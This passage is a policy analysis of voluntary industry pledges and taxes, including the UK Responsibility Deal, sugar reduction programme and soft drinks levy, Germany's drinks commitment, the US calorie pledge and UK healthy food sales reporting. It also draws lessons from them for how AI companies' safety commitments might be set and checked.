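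The pledge to remove a billion units of alcohol a year from the market did much better. The evaluators judged 36% of the actions under it likely to be due to the Deal and another 43% potentially due to it. The pledge was unusual in having a number and a deadline, which may have helped. But companies reported launching and promoting weaker drinks more often than reducing the alcohol in existing ones. The health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, cited the billion units as "real progress" in *New Responsibility Deal alcohol pledges published*, a government news story. Holmes et al. (2015), in *UK alcohol industry's billion units pledge*, argued that the official interim evaluation behind such claims was flawed.

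### What the progress reports left out

Even where a company had promised something new, the evaluators often couldn't tell whether it had kept the promise. Most of the food progress reports were unavailable when they looked. The department told them that reports for 2014 had overwritten those for 2013, and only two food pledges still had reports from 2012. Companies that signed the front-of-pack labelling pledge never had to file a delivery plan.

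The remaining reports were difficult to compare. The salt form included questions about how many of the 80 target categories applied to each company and how many targets it had met, but so many answers were missing that the evaluators could not work out a trend. On the calorie form, companies had the option of comparing their actions with what they had done before signing, and only one did. For menu labelling, the evaluators could compare nine companies over time, and all nine reported some progress. One of them also reported a steep drop in the share of its outlets with calorie labels, but this may be because it changed how it counted outlets.

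Reporting on alcohol was more complete but got worse. Among signatories whose plans might have contained something new, 92% filed a report in 2013 and 75% in 2014, and about one in seven of the 2014 reports repeated the previous year's text word for word. The department had also made the forms less demanding. In 2012, the alcohol labelling form had ten questions that called for figures, but by 2013 it had a single question that called for a description of the company's progress.

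Because of these gaps, a company that did nothing ran little risk of anyone finding out. The gaps don't show that companies broke their pledges, and some may have done more than they reported. A government that wants AI companies to go beyond their current safety testing could avoid part of this problem by recording what testing each company already does before the company signs.

### The defence of the Deal

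Susan Jebb, the Oxford professor who chaired the food network, welcomed the evaluation. She told Just Food in 2015 that "at least a third and possibly two-thirds" of the pledges were new actions and that companies were delivering on them. Her estimate of new actions is close to the evaluators' range of 26% to 63%, although her lower figure is somewhat higher than theirs. There is much less evidence that companies were delivering on the pledges. In the alcohol network, 59 of 93 progress reports indicated that the company had carried out its plan, but these were self-reports, and the food reports were too patchy to produce a comparable figure.

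Jebb also said that some work continued under the Deal that might otherwise have stopped. This is her best argument, because the Deal gets little or no credit under the evaluators' method for continuing an existing programme. After the government abandoned the earlier salt regime, some companies might well have lost interest without a pledge to meet. But nobody has tested this, and salt intake did not fall during these years as it had in the early years of the programme.

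The Food and Drink Federation, the manufacturers' trade body, defended the Deal from the start. In July 2011, it complained that a House of Lords committee had failed to recognise the Deal's benefits, as Food Manufacture's *Uniq to end yogurt production at Minsterley* (2011) reported. In a statement carried by FoodBev Media, it called the Deal one element among many rather than a "silver bullet", which is fair, since no set of food pledges could reverse obesity alone. It also denied in that statement that business set the agenda. This is hard to accept, because industry held three-quarters of the seats on the plenary group and the calorie pledge became much easier after the department consulted the companies that were supposed to sign it.

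The Federation also credited the calorie pledge with considerable cuts in sugar. Knai and colleagues replied that the progress reports did not support this, and that the sugar in British households' groceries had risen by 11% between 2006 and 2014. That figure doesn't refute the Federation's claim either, because the period begins five years before the Deal, and a larger population or more meals at home would also raise the total.

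Another industry figure told The Grocer that the food study was "policy-based evidence", and the Portman Group, which represents drinks companies, accused the evaluators of a record of campaigning against voluntary agreements. *Knai and colleagues' response to comments of the Portman Group* (2015) denies this and points out that the team had studied what makes such agreements work. The department that ran the Deal was also funding the research, so the team had no obvious financial reason to find fault with the Deal. The 2018 overview does go beyond the team's evidence when it concludes that the food and alcohol industries were "effectively unchanged". The team found little evidence of benefit, and found that the Deal's own reporting made a benefit hard to detect.

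Lansley's claim that the Deal would be faster and cheaper than legislation remains untested. Petticrew and colleagues point out that testing it would require knowing how a law that was never passed would have performed. Jebb called voluntary progress on food promotions "slow and inadequate", thought companies could hardly complain if a government regulated them, and supported a tax on sugary drinks. When the Conservatives won the election in May 2015, Just Food expected the Deal to last another five years, but Blanchard and colleagues say it ended that year.

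## The UK sugar reduction programme and the soft drinks levy

In 2016, the year after the Responsibility Deal ended, the British government asked food companies to cut sugar voluntarily and announced a tax on soft drinks that contained too much of it. Public Health England monitored both policies using sales data from the market research company Kantar. By 2020, average sugar content had fallen by 3.5% in foods covered by the voluntary programme and by 46% in drinks covered by the tax.

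Sugar is easier to take out of some products than others, and people were already buying less of it in soft drinks before the government announced the tax. Voluntary targets may therefore be more useful than those two numbers make them look.

### A target for food and a tax on drinks

According to *The sugar content of foods in the UK by category and company*, Public Health England set out targets for the voluntary sugar reduction programme in March 2017, citing the success of the earlier salt targets. Companies were to cut average sugar content by 5% by 2018 and by 20% by 2020, compared with 2015. The programme covered the foods that contribute most to children's sugar intake, such as biscuits, breakfast cereals, chocolate and yogurts, and it applied to restaurants as well as shops. Companies could change their recipes, sell smaller portions or steer customers towards less sugary products,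 but they faced no penalty if they did none of these.

George Osborne, then the chancellor, announced the Soft Drinks Industry Levy on 16 March 2016, and it took effect on 6 April 2018. Manufacturers and importers initially paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 g of sugar per 100 ml, 18p a litre on drinks with at least 5 g but less than 8 g, and 24p a litre on drinks with 8 g or more (Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues, 2020, *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry*). Pure fruit juice, drinks that were at least 75% milk, and companies selling less than a million litres a year were exempt. The rates did not change until April 2025, when the government began raising them to catch up with inflation.

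### How the thresholds reward new recipes

The tax per litre depends only on the drink's band. A manufacturer whose drink contains 5.2 g of sugar per 100 ml can save 18p a litre by removing 0.3 g. A typical drink in the top band contained 10.6 g, so its manufacturer had to remove more than half the sugar to escape the levy. Cutting the sugar to 8.1 g would have saved nothing, and cutting it to 7.9 g would have saved 6p a litre. If the levy had taxed every sugary drink at the same rate, manufacturers would have had little reason to make a partial cut.

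The two years' notice also mattered because it let companies change their recipes before they owed anything, and many did. The government had forecast that the levy would raise £520 million in its first year, but it raised £240 million, according to *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025), the government's response to a later consultation.

Companies had no tax reason to cut sugar further once a drink was below 5 g, and most of those that reformulated seem to have aimed just under that threshold. Brogaard and Vyas found in *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Institute for Fiscal Studies, 2026) that drinks with 4.5–5 g made up 2% of the litres sold before the levy and 10% afterwards. HMRC and HM Treasury acknowledged in their *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy consultation* (2025) that the threshold had in effect become a target. A law that required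 safety tests only for AI models above a certain size would give developers a similar reason to keep their models just below that size.

### The final results

The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities took over the sugar reduction programme in 2021 and published the final results for food in *Sugar reduction* (2022). The table shows the change in the average sugar content of food sold in shops.

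| Food | Change in sugar per 100 g, 2015–2020 |
|---|---|
| Breakfast cereals | −14.9% |
| Yogurts and fromage frais | −13.5% |
| Sweet spreads and sauces | −10.1% |
| Ice cream, lollies and sorbets | −7.2% |
| Pastries, buns and similar | −4.9% (from 2017) |
| Cakes | −3.2% (from 2017) |
| Biscuits | −3.1% |
| Sweets | −2.8% |
| Puddings | −2.3% |
| Chocolate | −0.9% |
| **All categories** | **−3.5%** |

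No category reached 20%. In restaurants, cafés and takeaways, average sugar content fell by only 0.2% between 2017 and 2020, though the data for these businesses were poorer. The Office could not test whether any of the changes were statistically significant, so some of the smaller ones may be due to chance.

The total amount of sugar that shops sold in these foods rose by 7.1%. Some of the rise was due to the pandemic, because the last year of data ran to September 2020 and included six months in which people ate more at home. The Office could not say how much of the rise the pandemic caused.

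The public also can't see every company's results. Under Kantar's terms, the Office needed each company's permission to publish its results. Of the 106 companies it asked, 58 agreed, five refused and 43 did not reply. The government had therefore independently measured the companies' performance but could not use publicity to pressure nearly half of them.

The latest official statistics on drinks, *Sugar reduction in drinks* (2025), cover 2015 to 2024. According to *New statistics reveal significant sugar reduction*, a summary by the campaign group Action on Sugar, the average sugar content of drinks subject to the levy fell by 47.4%. The total sugar in these drinks fell by 39.8%, even though shops sold 13.5% more of them. The average had already fallen by 46% by 2020, so the levy seems to have produced one large round of reformulation, after which companies had little reason to continue.

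### What the averages hide

The figures for food in shops and for levied drinks are *sales-weighted averages*, which weight each product's sugar content by the amount sold. A company therefore gets little credit for improving a product that hardly anyone buys. However, the averages reflect changes in what people buy as well as changes in recipes.

Suppose a company sells 100 tonnes each of two products, one with 30 g of sugar per 100 g and the other with 10 g. The sales-weighted average is 20 g, and the products contain 40 tonnes of sugar in total. The company then cuts the sweeter product to 27 g, and its sales rise by half, to 150 tonnes. The recipe has improved by 10%. But the sweeter product now makes up 60% of sales instead of 50%, so the average rises to 20.2 g:

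(150 × 27 + 100 × 10) ÷ 250 = 20.2

Total sugar rises 26%, to 50.5 tonnes, but a simple average, which ignores sales, falls from 20 g to 18.5 g. The company could truthfully report the lower average as progress, and a campaigner who said it was selling a quarter more sugar would also be right.

Average sugar content can also fall without any change to recipes. *Sugar reduction* attributes most of the 10.1% fall for sweet spreads to higher sales of peanut butter, which contains much less sugar than jam or chocolate spread. Across the whole programme, however, changes in what people bought offset part of the reduction. Total sales of the foods rose by 8.1% and the sugar in them by 7.1%, so a tonne of food contained only about 1% less sugar than in 2015. The official figure of 3.5% is higher, probably because it doesn't fully count shifts between categories, such as the 27.8% rise in chocolate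 sales.

Bottled milkshakes and other milk-based drinks are the real case closest to the example. Their average sugar content fell by 32.4%, but sales rose by 53.2%, and customers got 30.3% more sugar from them in total. The first two figures don't multiply to give the third, probably because the average excludes the sugar that occurs naturally in milk and the total includes it.

### How much the levy added

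The 46% fall in the sugar content of drinks is a before-and-after figure, so it includes any change that would have happened without the levy. Several research teams have tried to estimate that change.

Scarborough and colleagues collected about 210,000 observations of drinks on supermarket websites between September 2015 and February 2019. Before the levy was announced, 51.7% of the drinks that could fall under it had more than 5 g of sugar per 100 ml. By February 2019, 15.4% did, 33.8 percentage points lower than if the earlier trend had continued. The same measure fell by 7.9 points for exempt juices and milk drinks. The researchers took this as little evidence of an effect, but subtracting all of it still leaves a drop of about 26 points.

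The timing also suggests that the levy caused the drop. Seven weeks after the announcement, almost nothing had changed. Most of the drop came in the months around April 2018, when companies had to start paying. The clustering just below 5 g is even stronger evidence, since a general shift in taste towards less sugary drinks would not lead companies to stop at 4.9 g.

Other studies also found that manufacturers cut the sugar in their recipes. *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* compared the same fizzy drinks in 2014 and 2018 and found large cuts. Before the government announced the levy, only Tesco and Asda had publicly said that they would gradually reduce the sugar in their drinks. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy* followed one large supermarket until March 2020 and found that the share of drinks below the levy's sugar threshold kept rising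 slowly after the levy began.

It is much less clear how far the levy reduced sugar consumption. *Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK* (Bandy, Scarborough and colleagues, 2020) found that the sugar sold in soft drinks fell by 30% per person between 2015 and 2018, but it did not adjust for earlier trends. *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households* (Rogers, Pell and colleagues, 2023) adjusted for them and found a far smaller reduction. It used the shopping records of about 22,000 households to project the trend from the two years before the levy was announced, then compared the projection with purchases in March 2019. Households were getting 8 g less sugar a week from soft drinks than projected, a reduction of 2.7%, or about half a gram per person per day.

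This paper replaced a 2021 *BMJ* paper that the team retracted after discovering that they had weighted the households incorrectly. The team also studied the period between the levy's announcement and its start, in *Anticipatory changes in British household purchases of soft drinks*. At the end of that period, sugar purchases were 1.7% higher than expected, so the benefit came only once companies had to pay the levy.

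The 2.7% is much smaller than the 46% partly because Rogers and colleagues counted all soft drinks, including plain milk and fruit juice, and drinks that the levy did not cover supplied about two-thirds of the sugar. The main reason is that they compared purchases with those expected without the levy, and households were already buying fewer of the most sugary drinks each year before the levy. The sugar households bought in drinks subject to the levy fell from about 120 g a week before the announcement to about 70 g in the year after the levy began, but the study implies that most of this fall would have happened anyway.

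That is uncertain because the researchers had only two years of data from before the announcement and had to project them three years ahead. They acknowledge that the steep decline might not have continued. Part of the decline may also have come from companies changing their recipes because they feared a tax, before the government announced one. If so, the study's counterfactual includes some of the effect of that threat.

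Other estimates are much higher. Brogaard and Vyas rely on one by Dickson, Gehrsitz and Kemp, who found that the levy cut calories from soft drinks by 18 per person per day, equivalent to four or five grams of sugar. Nearly 80% of the cut came from new recipes and the rest from people switching drinks. FoodIngredientsFirst's *UK soft drink levy “significantly” reduced sugar consumption, research finds* (2024) reports that sugar from drinks fell by similar amounts in the levy's first year: 3 g a day for children and 5.2 g for adults. But adults' sugar intake from all food and drink fell by 10.9 g, and something other than the tax on drinks probably caused part of that fall.

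The evidence that the levy changed recipes is therefore strong, but estimates of how much sugar it removed from people's diets differ about tenfold. The food programme has not been tested as strictly. Its 3.5% is also a before-and-after figure, and some of the cuts in cereals and yogurts might have happened without a target. The 3.5% for food is not comparable with the 2.7% for drinks, because only the drinks figure subtracts the earlier trend.

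The levy doesn't seem to have cost the industry much. Rogers and colleagues cite research that found no lasting harm to the share prices or turnover of British soft drinks companies.

### Whether drinks were simply easier

A manufacturer can replace the sugar in a fizzy drink with water and a small amount of sweetener. Sugar makes up much of a chocolate bar, so something else has to take its place without spoiling the texture. On this view, the levy did well because it applied to the product that was easiest to reformulate, and a tax on chocolate would have raised prices without changing many recipes.

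This is a good explanation of the 0.9% for chocolate. It doesn't explain why so many other foods missed the target by so much, since companies cut sugar in cereals and yogurts by around 14% in the same five years. Some drinks are also hard to change. The voluntary programme asked companies to cut the sugar in pure fruit juice by 5%, and by 2020 they had cut it by 1.7% in single juices and 2.8% in blends. The sugar in juice comes from the fruit, so manufacturers can do little about it.

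Milk-based drinks are more informative because they were exempt from the levy and had a voluntary target of a 20% sugar reduction by 2021. Companies cut the drinks' average sugar content by 29.7% between 2017 and 2020. HMRC and HM Treasury called this considerably less than the 46% cut in drinks subject to the levy, but that cut took five years rather than three, so both work out at around 11% a year. The milk drinks' reduction looks somewhat larger in this comparison because their figure excludes the natural sugar in milk, but companies still beat the voluntary target.

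They had a reason to beat it, because the 2018 guidelines for these drinks, also titled *Sugar reduction*, told them that their progress would count when the Treasury reviewed the exemption in 2020. They could therefore expect a tax if they did badly, and they had just seen the government introduce one for other drinks. By 2024, the cut had reached only 32.4%, so progress seems to have slowed after the review date passed. This is one small category, and the tax threat may not have been the cause, but the result fits the pattern that the salt programme suggested.

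### Germany's voluntary commitment on soft drinks

The best answer to the objection about chocolate is to compare the levy with a voluntary agreement that also covered soft drinks. Germany had no tax on sugary drinks and relied on the industry's voluntary commitment to cut their average sugar content by 15% between 2015 and 2025. *Interim Evaluation of Germany's Sugar Reduction Strategy for Soft Drinks* (von Philipsborn, Huizinga and colleagues, 2023) compared the results with Britain's, using sales data from the same market research company for both countries.

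| | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Average sugar in 2015 (g per 100 ml) | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Average sugar in 2021 (g per 100 ml) | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Change in average sugar | −2% | −29% |
| Change in sugar sold per person | −4% | −28% |

Steady progress towards Germany's 15% target would have meant a 9% cut by 2021. The average had been falling by 0.2% a year before 2015 and fell by 0.4% a year afterwards, so the commitment made little difference even if it caused all of the improvement. German companies didn't publish the target until 2019. According to industry sources, they measured it from 2015 to count reductions they had already made.

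The two countries started from the same average, so it was presumably technically possible for German companies to go much further. But von Philipsborn and colleagues did not try to show what caused the difference, and the British fall includes the decline already under way before the levy. They also chose Britain as an example of best practice, so the study compares a weak voluntary agreement with one of the better taxes. The British figure is lower than the official 46% because the study covers a different range of drinks and includes those sold in restaurants and bars.

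A more demanding voluntary agreement might have done better than Germany's. Food and Drink Technology's *Sugar in Dutch soft drinks decreases by 38.2% since 2012* (2025) reports that the Dutch industry promised to cut calories by 30% by 2025 and met that target in 2021. The 38.2% figure comes from the industry, covers 12 years and partly reflects the launch of more low-sugar drinks. If it is roughly right, drinks companies can make large cuts without a tax like Britain's, and the German result is evidence against Germany's agreement more than against voluntary agreements in general.

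The German government seems to have lost patience. In October 2026, it approved a draft tax with the same 5 g and 8 g thresholds as Britain's (Henry, 2026, *Germany approves draft sugar tax on soft drinks*). Companies would pay €0.26 a litre on drinks in the lower band and €0.32 on those above it. The tax would start on 1 July 2027 if parliament agrees.

### The extension of the levy from 2028

Britain is also tightening its tax. In April 2025, the government proposed lowering the threshold from 5 g to 4 g and ending the exemption for milk-based drinks and substitutes such as sweetened oat drinks. Soft drinks companies complained that the government was "moving the goalposts" after they had spent money getting below 5 g, and said that many drinks were already close to the technical limit.

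On 25 November 2025, the government settled on 4.5 g. It kept the plan to tax milk-based drinks and milk substitutes with added sugar, but with an allowance for the natural sugar in milk. It delayed the start from April 2027 to 1 January 2028 to give companies more time, and promised no further changes to the levy during the current Parliament.

Manufacturers of milk-based drinks will pay the soft drinks levy even though they beat their voluntary target. The government's reasons were that many of these drinks were still very sugary and that the total sugar from them had risen. But a company that cuts sugar to avoid a tax may be less willing to do so again if it is taxed anyway. Governments that threaten legislation to make AI companies keep their voluntary commitments would face the same problem if they legislated regardless of what the companies did.

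The extension will probably achieve little. Brogaard and Vyas estimate that it will cut purchases by 0.3 calories per person per day, compared with 18 for the original levy. It affects fewer drinks, and those just below 5 g need only a small change to avoid the levy again. In their model, the sugar people get from soft drinks falls by about 2.1% if no company reformulates, but by only 1.1% if companies reformulate 65% of the newly taxed products, as the government assumes. A drink that goes from 4.9 g to 4.4 g loses very little sugar, and because its price doesn't rise, its customers have no reason to switch to a diet version.

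The predicted effects are small enough that different assumptions about shoppers could change them, and the model leaves out drinks bought in cafés and restaurants. Still, it suggests that a threshold works well when many products are far above it and badly when most are already close to it. Brogaard and Vyas calculate that raising the rate on the most sugary drinks by about 7p a litre would cut sugar by the same amount on average, and by more among the households that buy the most.

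The government has no plans for a similar tax on food. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2024 that voluntary measures had failed, but the government cited the practical difficulties of using taxes to change food recipes and said it would rely on voluntary and regulatory measures instead.

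## Company reporting in the US calorie pledge and on UK healthy food sales

Sixteen of America's largest food companies promised in 2010 to sell 1.5 trillion fewer calories a year by 2015, and agreed to let outside researchers check the result. By 2012, they were selling 6.4 trillion fewer. The pledge had better monitoring than any of the British agreements, but it probably achieved very little, because the companies' calorie sales were already falling when they made it.

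In Britain, food companies decide for themselves whether to publish figures on how healthy their sales are, and which figures to use. The government promised in July 2025 to make large companies report, but by November 2026 it had not begun to consult on the rules.

### The size of the American pledge

The 16 companies, which included Coca-Cola, PepsiCo, Kellogg, Kraft and Mars, launched the Healthy Weight Commitment in October 2009. Blanchard and colleagues report that in May 2010 the companies signed an agreement, announced by the White House, with Partnership for a Healthier America, a charity connected to Michelle Obama's campaign against childhood obesity. They agreed to sell 1 trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007, and 1.5 trillion fewer in 2015. According to the charity's *Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation*, they planned to do this by selling more low-calorie products, changing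 recipes and shrinking single portions.

The target applied to the 16 companies combined, so one company could sell more calories than before and still share credit for meeting it if the others reduced theirs by enough.

The 1.5 trillion calories a year came to about 14 a day per person in the US, roughly a teaspoon of sugar. Slining, Ng and Popkin (2012), in *Food Companies' Calorie-Reduction Pledges to Improve U.S. Diet*, calculated that this was 2.2% of the calories the companies had sold in 2007, and 0.8% of those in all packaged food and drink. A blog post, U.S. Food Policy's *Independent analysis of the Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation trillion calorie pledge* (2014), complained that hardly anyone can judge a total in trillions and said companies should state such targets per person.

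The companies based the number on published health research that estimated how many calories Americans would have to cut to stop gaining too much weight. They took on a quarter of that cut because their products supplied about a quarter of the calories Americans ate. But this calculation left out how far their sales were likely to fall anyway.

### How the evaluators counted calories

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Food Companies' Calorie-Reduction Pledges to Improve U.S. Diet* (2013) describes the pledge as the first for which major food companies had accepted an independent evaluation. The foundation, a health charity, paid for the evaluation, and a team at the University of North Carolina carried it out. A committee of independent scientists reviewed the team's methods.

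The team bought two sets of records from Nielsen, a market research company, and used no confidential company data. One set came from shop tills and showed how many units of each barcoded product sold each week. The other came from more than 50,000 households that scanned the groceries they brought home. The researchers matched each barcode to the product's nutrition label and multiplied the calories by the amount sold. For 2007, they found labels for products that made up 97% of the volume in the till records. Those records left out Walmart and the warehouse clubs, so the team estimated those shops' sales from the household records. The food companies confirmed which products were theirs.

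Any other research group could have bought the same data and repeated the work, which was a big improvement on companies' patchy self-reports under the Responsibility Deal.

The totals were still sensitive to the method. Slining and colleagues put the companies' 2007 sales at 67.3 trillion calories, but the final evaluation put them at 60.4 trillion, a difference more than four times the size of the pledge. The team had said it would revise its product categories, which may explain some of the difference. The later fall in calories sold is probably real if the team counted both years in the same way.

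### More than four times the target

Ng, Slining and Popkin (2014), in *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge*, found that the companies sold 10.6% fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007. The drop of 6.4 trillion calories was six times the target for 2012 and more than four times the target for 2015. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation announced in *Major Food, Beverage Companies Remove 6.4 Trillion Calories from U.S. Marketplace* (2014) that the companies had exceeded their 2015 pledge by more than 400%. The correct figure is 327%, because 6.4 trillion is 427% of the 1.5 trillion pledged.

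The companies also seemed to have done much better than their competitors. The calories they sold fell by 78 per person per day, compared with 11 for other national brands and a similar amount for supermarkets' own brands. The 16 companies had sold about a third of the packaged calories in 2007 but accounted for almost four-fifths of the fall. An independent team had measured the fall and made the comparison, and both suggested that the pledge had succeeded.

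The dates give reason to doubt that the agreement caused the fall in calories sold. The sales evaluation compared 2007 with 2012, so it can't show when in those five years the fall happened. If sales fell steadily, by about 1.3 trillion calories a year, the companies would have reached their 2015 target during 2009, before they signed the agreement. Like the German soft drinks industry, they had chosen a starting year that let them count reductions made before the agreement.

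### The trend before the pledge

In a companion paper with the same main title, *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge*, the same team estimated what would have happened without the pledge (Ng and Popkin, 2014). They used household records to estimate how purchases by families with children had been changing from 2000 to 2007, then compared purchases over the next five years with what that trend would have produced. They adjusted for food prices, the recession that began in late 2007, and changes in the kinds of households buying food.

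Popkin said in UNC Gillings School's *Study shows food and beverage companies exceed caloric cut pledge* that, after the adjustments, families bought 101 fewer calories of packaged food per person per day in 2012 than in 2007. But purchases from all types of brand had been falling before the pledge. Afterwards, purchases from the 16 companies fell by less than expected, while purchases from other brands fell by more. If purchases from the 16 companies had followed their earlier trend, these families would have bought 42 fewer calories per person per day from them in 2012 than they did. That shortfall is three times the 14 calories the companies had promised to remove.

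The two papers are consistent with each other. If a company's sales were on course to fall by 100 calories and fell by 80, it did worse than expected but still cut far more than a competitor whose sales were on course to fall by 5 and fell by 10. The 16 companies' sales were probably already on course to fall steeply because of what they made. In 2007, they supplied 58% of the calories from fizzy drinks and 74% of those from breakfast cereals. In *The food industry's trillion calorie reduction challenge evaluated* (Food Politics, 2014), the nutritionist Marion Nestle attributed the fall mainly to Americans buying fewer sugary drinks and cereals.

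The 42-calorie shortfall does not establish that the pledge made things worse, because it depends on a steep decline continuing for another five years, the same assumption that weakened the estimates for British salt. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that the study counted 2008 as the start of the pledge, although the companies launched it in late 2009. Some of the shortfall may therefore have arisen before the pledge began. The study found no sign that the pledge had helped, but a benefit of 14 calories a day, which is all the companies promised, would be hard to detect with a projection this uncertain.

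Dariush Mozaffarian, a nutrition researcher at Tufts University, was harsher, calling the pledge a "sham" in a commentary quoted by Food Politics. He said it only reflected existing trends and that the companies were well aware of them. The second paper supports his claim that the pledge reflected existing trends. Neither paper covers what the companies knew, but a company would almost certainly notice a long decline in its own sales.

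### What the target rewarded

The pledge also counted calories as removed if the 16 companies stopped selling them for any reason. U.S. Food Policy noted that packaged food was losing customers, mostly to restaurants. When a family replaced a frozen pizza with a takeaway one, the companies moved closer to their target, even if the takeaway was larger. They would also have moved closer by losing customers to a competitor outside the agreement. A target for calories per portion would have been harder to meet by accident, though companies could have met it by making portions smaller and selling more of them.

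The favorable results came out before the comparison with the earlier trend. In May 2013, the companies' foundation announced that it had more than met its goal, according to a blog post by Nestle (2013). The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation published the 6.4 trillion figure the following January, and the comparison appeared in a journal in September 2014. Partnership for a Healthier America gave the companies' foundation an award in 2016, and its account of the pledge credits the companies with the full 6.4 trillion.

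The evaluation also seems to have ended early. The team had planned to repeat it with data for 2015 and to study what children ate. The Global Food Research Program's *Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation's Marketplace Pledge*, the team's own summary, lists only the two papers with results up to 2012. Purchases of packaged calories did not fall between 2011 and 2012, so results for later years might have been much less impressive.

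An AI company could make a similar pledge to spend twice as much on safety testing in 2028 as in 2024. If its total budget more than doubled over that period, it could keep the promise and pass an audit while giving testing a smaller share of its money. Recording what each company does in the year before it signs would not be enough to detect this. The American evaluators had a baseline year, but needed seven more years of data to find out that the fall continued an earlier trend.

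### Britain's delayed reporting law

In Britain, the argument has been about getting companies to publish figures at all. A House of Lords committee judged voluntary measures a failure in October 2024, and the following July the government's ten-year health plan promised mandatory reporting and targets. The Obesity Health Alliance says the policy would require large food businesses to measure, report and improve the healthiness of what they sell.

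The government planned to consult on the details in spring 2026, according to *Healthy food sales reporting*, a blog post by the Food Foundation, a charity that tracks large food businesses. Spring passed without a consultation. On 12 November, 68 health organisations and experts wrote to the health secretary asking for an immediate consultation, with a timetable for introducing the policy before the next election. They had reason to worry about time, because after the consultation the government still has to choose a measure, set the targets and pass the rules, and companies then need a full year of sales to report on.

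The Food Foundation's *The State of the Nation's Food Industry spotlight report 2026* (2026), published a week after the letter, found that only one of 42 companies had set a new target for healthy food sales since the previous year. The charity concluded that voluntary reporting had stalled.

That count covers only new targets, so it doesn't show how many companies already had targets or whether they were meeting them. Some companies may also be waiting to see what the law will require before they set a target. If so, promising a law and then delaying it may be worse for a while than promising nothing, because it gives companies a reason to wait without yet requiring them to act.

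The same 2026 review found more enthusiasm for beans. Twenty-nine businesses had a public target to sell more of them, and 86% of these had seen sales rise. This promise is easier to make because a company can sell more beans without selling less of anything else. As with the American figure, the 86% doesn't show that the targets worked, since bean sales might have been rising anyway.

### Why companies' figures don't match

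The Food Foundation found in a blog post that many more businesses had begun to report sales of healthy food by 2025, but they measured them inconsistently, and the charity warned that companies could game the measures. Most of the difficulty comes from deciding what counts as healthy. The UK government uses a scoring system, the Nutrient Profiling Model, to decide which products face restrictions on advertising and promotion. Higher scores are worse, and food scoring 4 or more counts as "less healthy".

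A company can use these scores in at least two ways. It can publish the sales-weighted average score of its products, or the share of its sales from products on the healthy side of the cut-off. Suppose a company sells equal amounts of a soup that scores 5 and a biscuit that scores 15, and can afford to improve only one of them.

| | Average score | Share of sales from healthier products |
|---|---|---|
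| Before any change | 10 | 0% |
| Soup improved from 5 to 3 | 9 | 50% |
| Biscuit improved from 15 to 11 | 8 | 0% |

Improving the biscuit improves the average more, but only improving the soup changes the share. If each company chooses its own measure, it can choose the one that makes it look better, and nobody can rank the companies. Like the soft drinks levy, the share encourages companies to concentrate on products just above the line. Companies would also have to agree whether to count sales by weight or by value, since a company that sells cheap biscuits and expensive fish will look healthier by value.

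Industry-wide figures don't show how individual companies performed. The Food and Drink Federation reports that the average score of its members' products improved from 3.8 in 2021 to 3.3 in 2025. That average is on the healthy side of the threshold, but shoppers and ministers cannot tell from it which members are on the unhealthy side, or whether the improvement came from new recipes.

Premier Foods, which makes Mr Kipling cakes, published the share of its sales from healthier products in its annual report for the year to March 2026. The Grocer's *Is Premier Foods' healthy sales reporting all it seems?* reports that Premier used measures that officials had developed with the industry over two years. The Food Foundation named Premier the most transparent manufacturer, a judgement about its disclosure and not about how healthy its products are.

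In September 2026, Premier and four other manufacturers (Carlsberg Britvic, Danone North Europe, KP Snacks and Nomad Foods) promised to publish the same measure. From 2027, each will report its sales-weighted average score for 2026, according to FoodBev Media's *UK food and drink manufacturers to publish healthy food sales data*. Readers will then be able to compare the five with each other, but not with companies that publish a different measure or none.

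A common measure is still self-reported if companies calculate it themselves. To check it, an outsider needs to know what is in each product and how much of it the company sold. The American evaluators showed that researchers can estimate this from labels and purchased sales records, and the Food and Drink Federation's average uses similar market research data. In Britain, the main obstacle has been needing companies' permission to publish, as in the sugar programme. A reporting law could remove that obstacle if it gave officials the right to check companies' figures and publish what they found.

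AI companies' safety results are also hard to compare and to confirm. If two companies each report that a model passed its tests for biological risk, but the tests were different, a reader can't tell which model is safer. Even if they used the same test, someone outside the companies would have to run it to confirm the scores. The American team didn't need the food companies' help because shops keep records of everything they sell. An outsider can test an AI model once it is on sale, but can't buy a record of how it performed before release.

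### Why five manufacturers asked for a law

The five manufacturers also asked the government to make reporting compulsory before the next election. Part of the reason is that a company that reports alone gives journalists and campaigners a number to criticise, while a competitor with worse products can avoid criticism by publishing nothing. Once everyone has to report, a middling score no longer looks bad, and a company that has spent money on better recipes can prove it. Health campaigners similarly argue that common rules would give companies the confidence to invest in healthier products.

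A law would also cost these companies less than it would cost others. In Retail Times' *Food and drink manufacturers lead push for world-first healthy food sales reporting* (2026), Karen Betts, the Food and Drink Federation's chief executive, said the group would report "data that companies already hold". She also said the companies could test the best ways of reporting and help the government design the law. That would be useful to officials, but it would also give the companies early influence over what everyone has to measure. The Grocer suggested that Premier's decision to publish early could disrupt the government's proposals.

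They care a good deal about which measure is used. The five want to use the 2004 version of the scoring system, and they argue in their letter that the newer version is too complicated to introduce in time. Confectionery Production's *FDF calls on government to re-evaluate product nutritional profiling* reports that the Federation wants the government to bring in compulsory reporting instead of changing the scoring system at all. The Grocer reports its complaint that a change would penalise companies that have spent fortunes on reformulation. The complaint is not unreasonable, since the makers of milk-based drinks could say the same about the soft drinks levy. But it means that the industry is asking for compulsory reporting partly to avoid a scoring change that it likes less.

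The companies asked for a duty to report, the milder of the two duties the government promised. A company can comply by publishing a very poor score every year, while a duty to meet targets would require it to change what it sells.

The Federation originally opposed compulsory reporting but came to support it in 2025, after Tesco and then other supermarkets called for it. Tesco's chief executive and the company's charity partners wrote jointly to the health secretary, and The Grocer found that the vast majority of leading supermarkets agreed. Supermarkets could expect to compare well, given their better record on the salt targets. By the time the manufacturers joined in, a law was looking more likely, and they had more to gain from shaping it than from resisting it. Some AI companies have also asked for regulation, and how to interpret their requests similarly depends on what they already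 do, which rule they are asking for, and what they would otherwise face.

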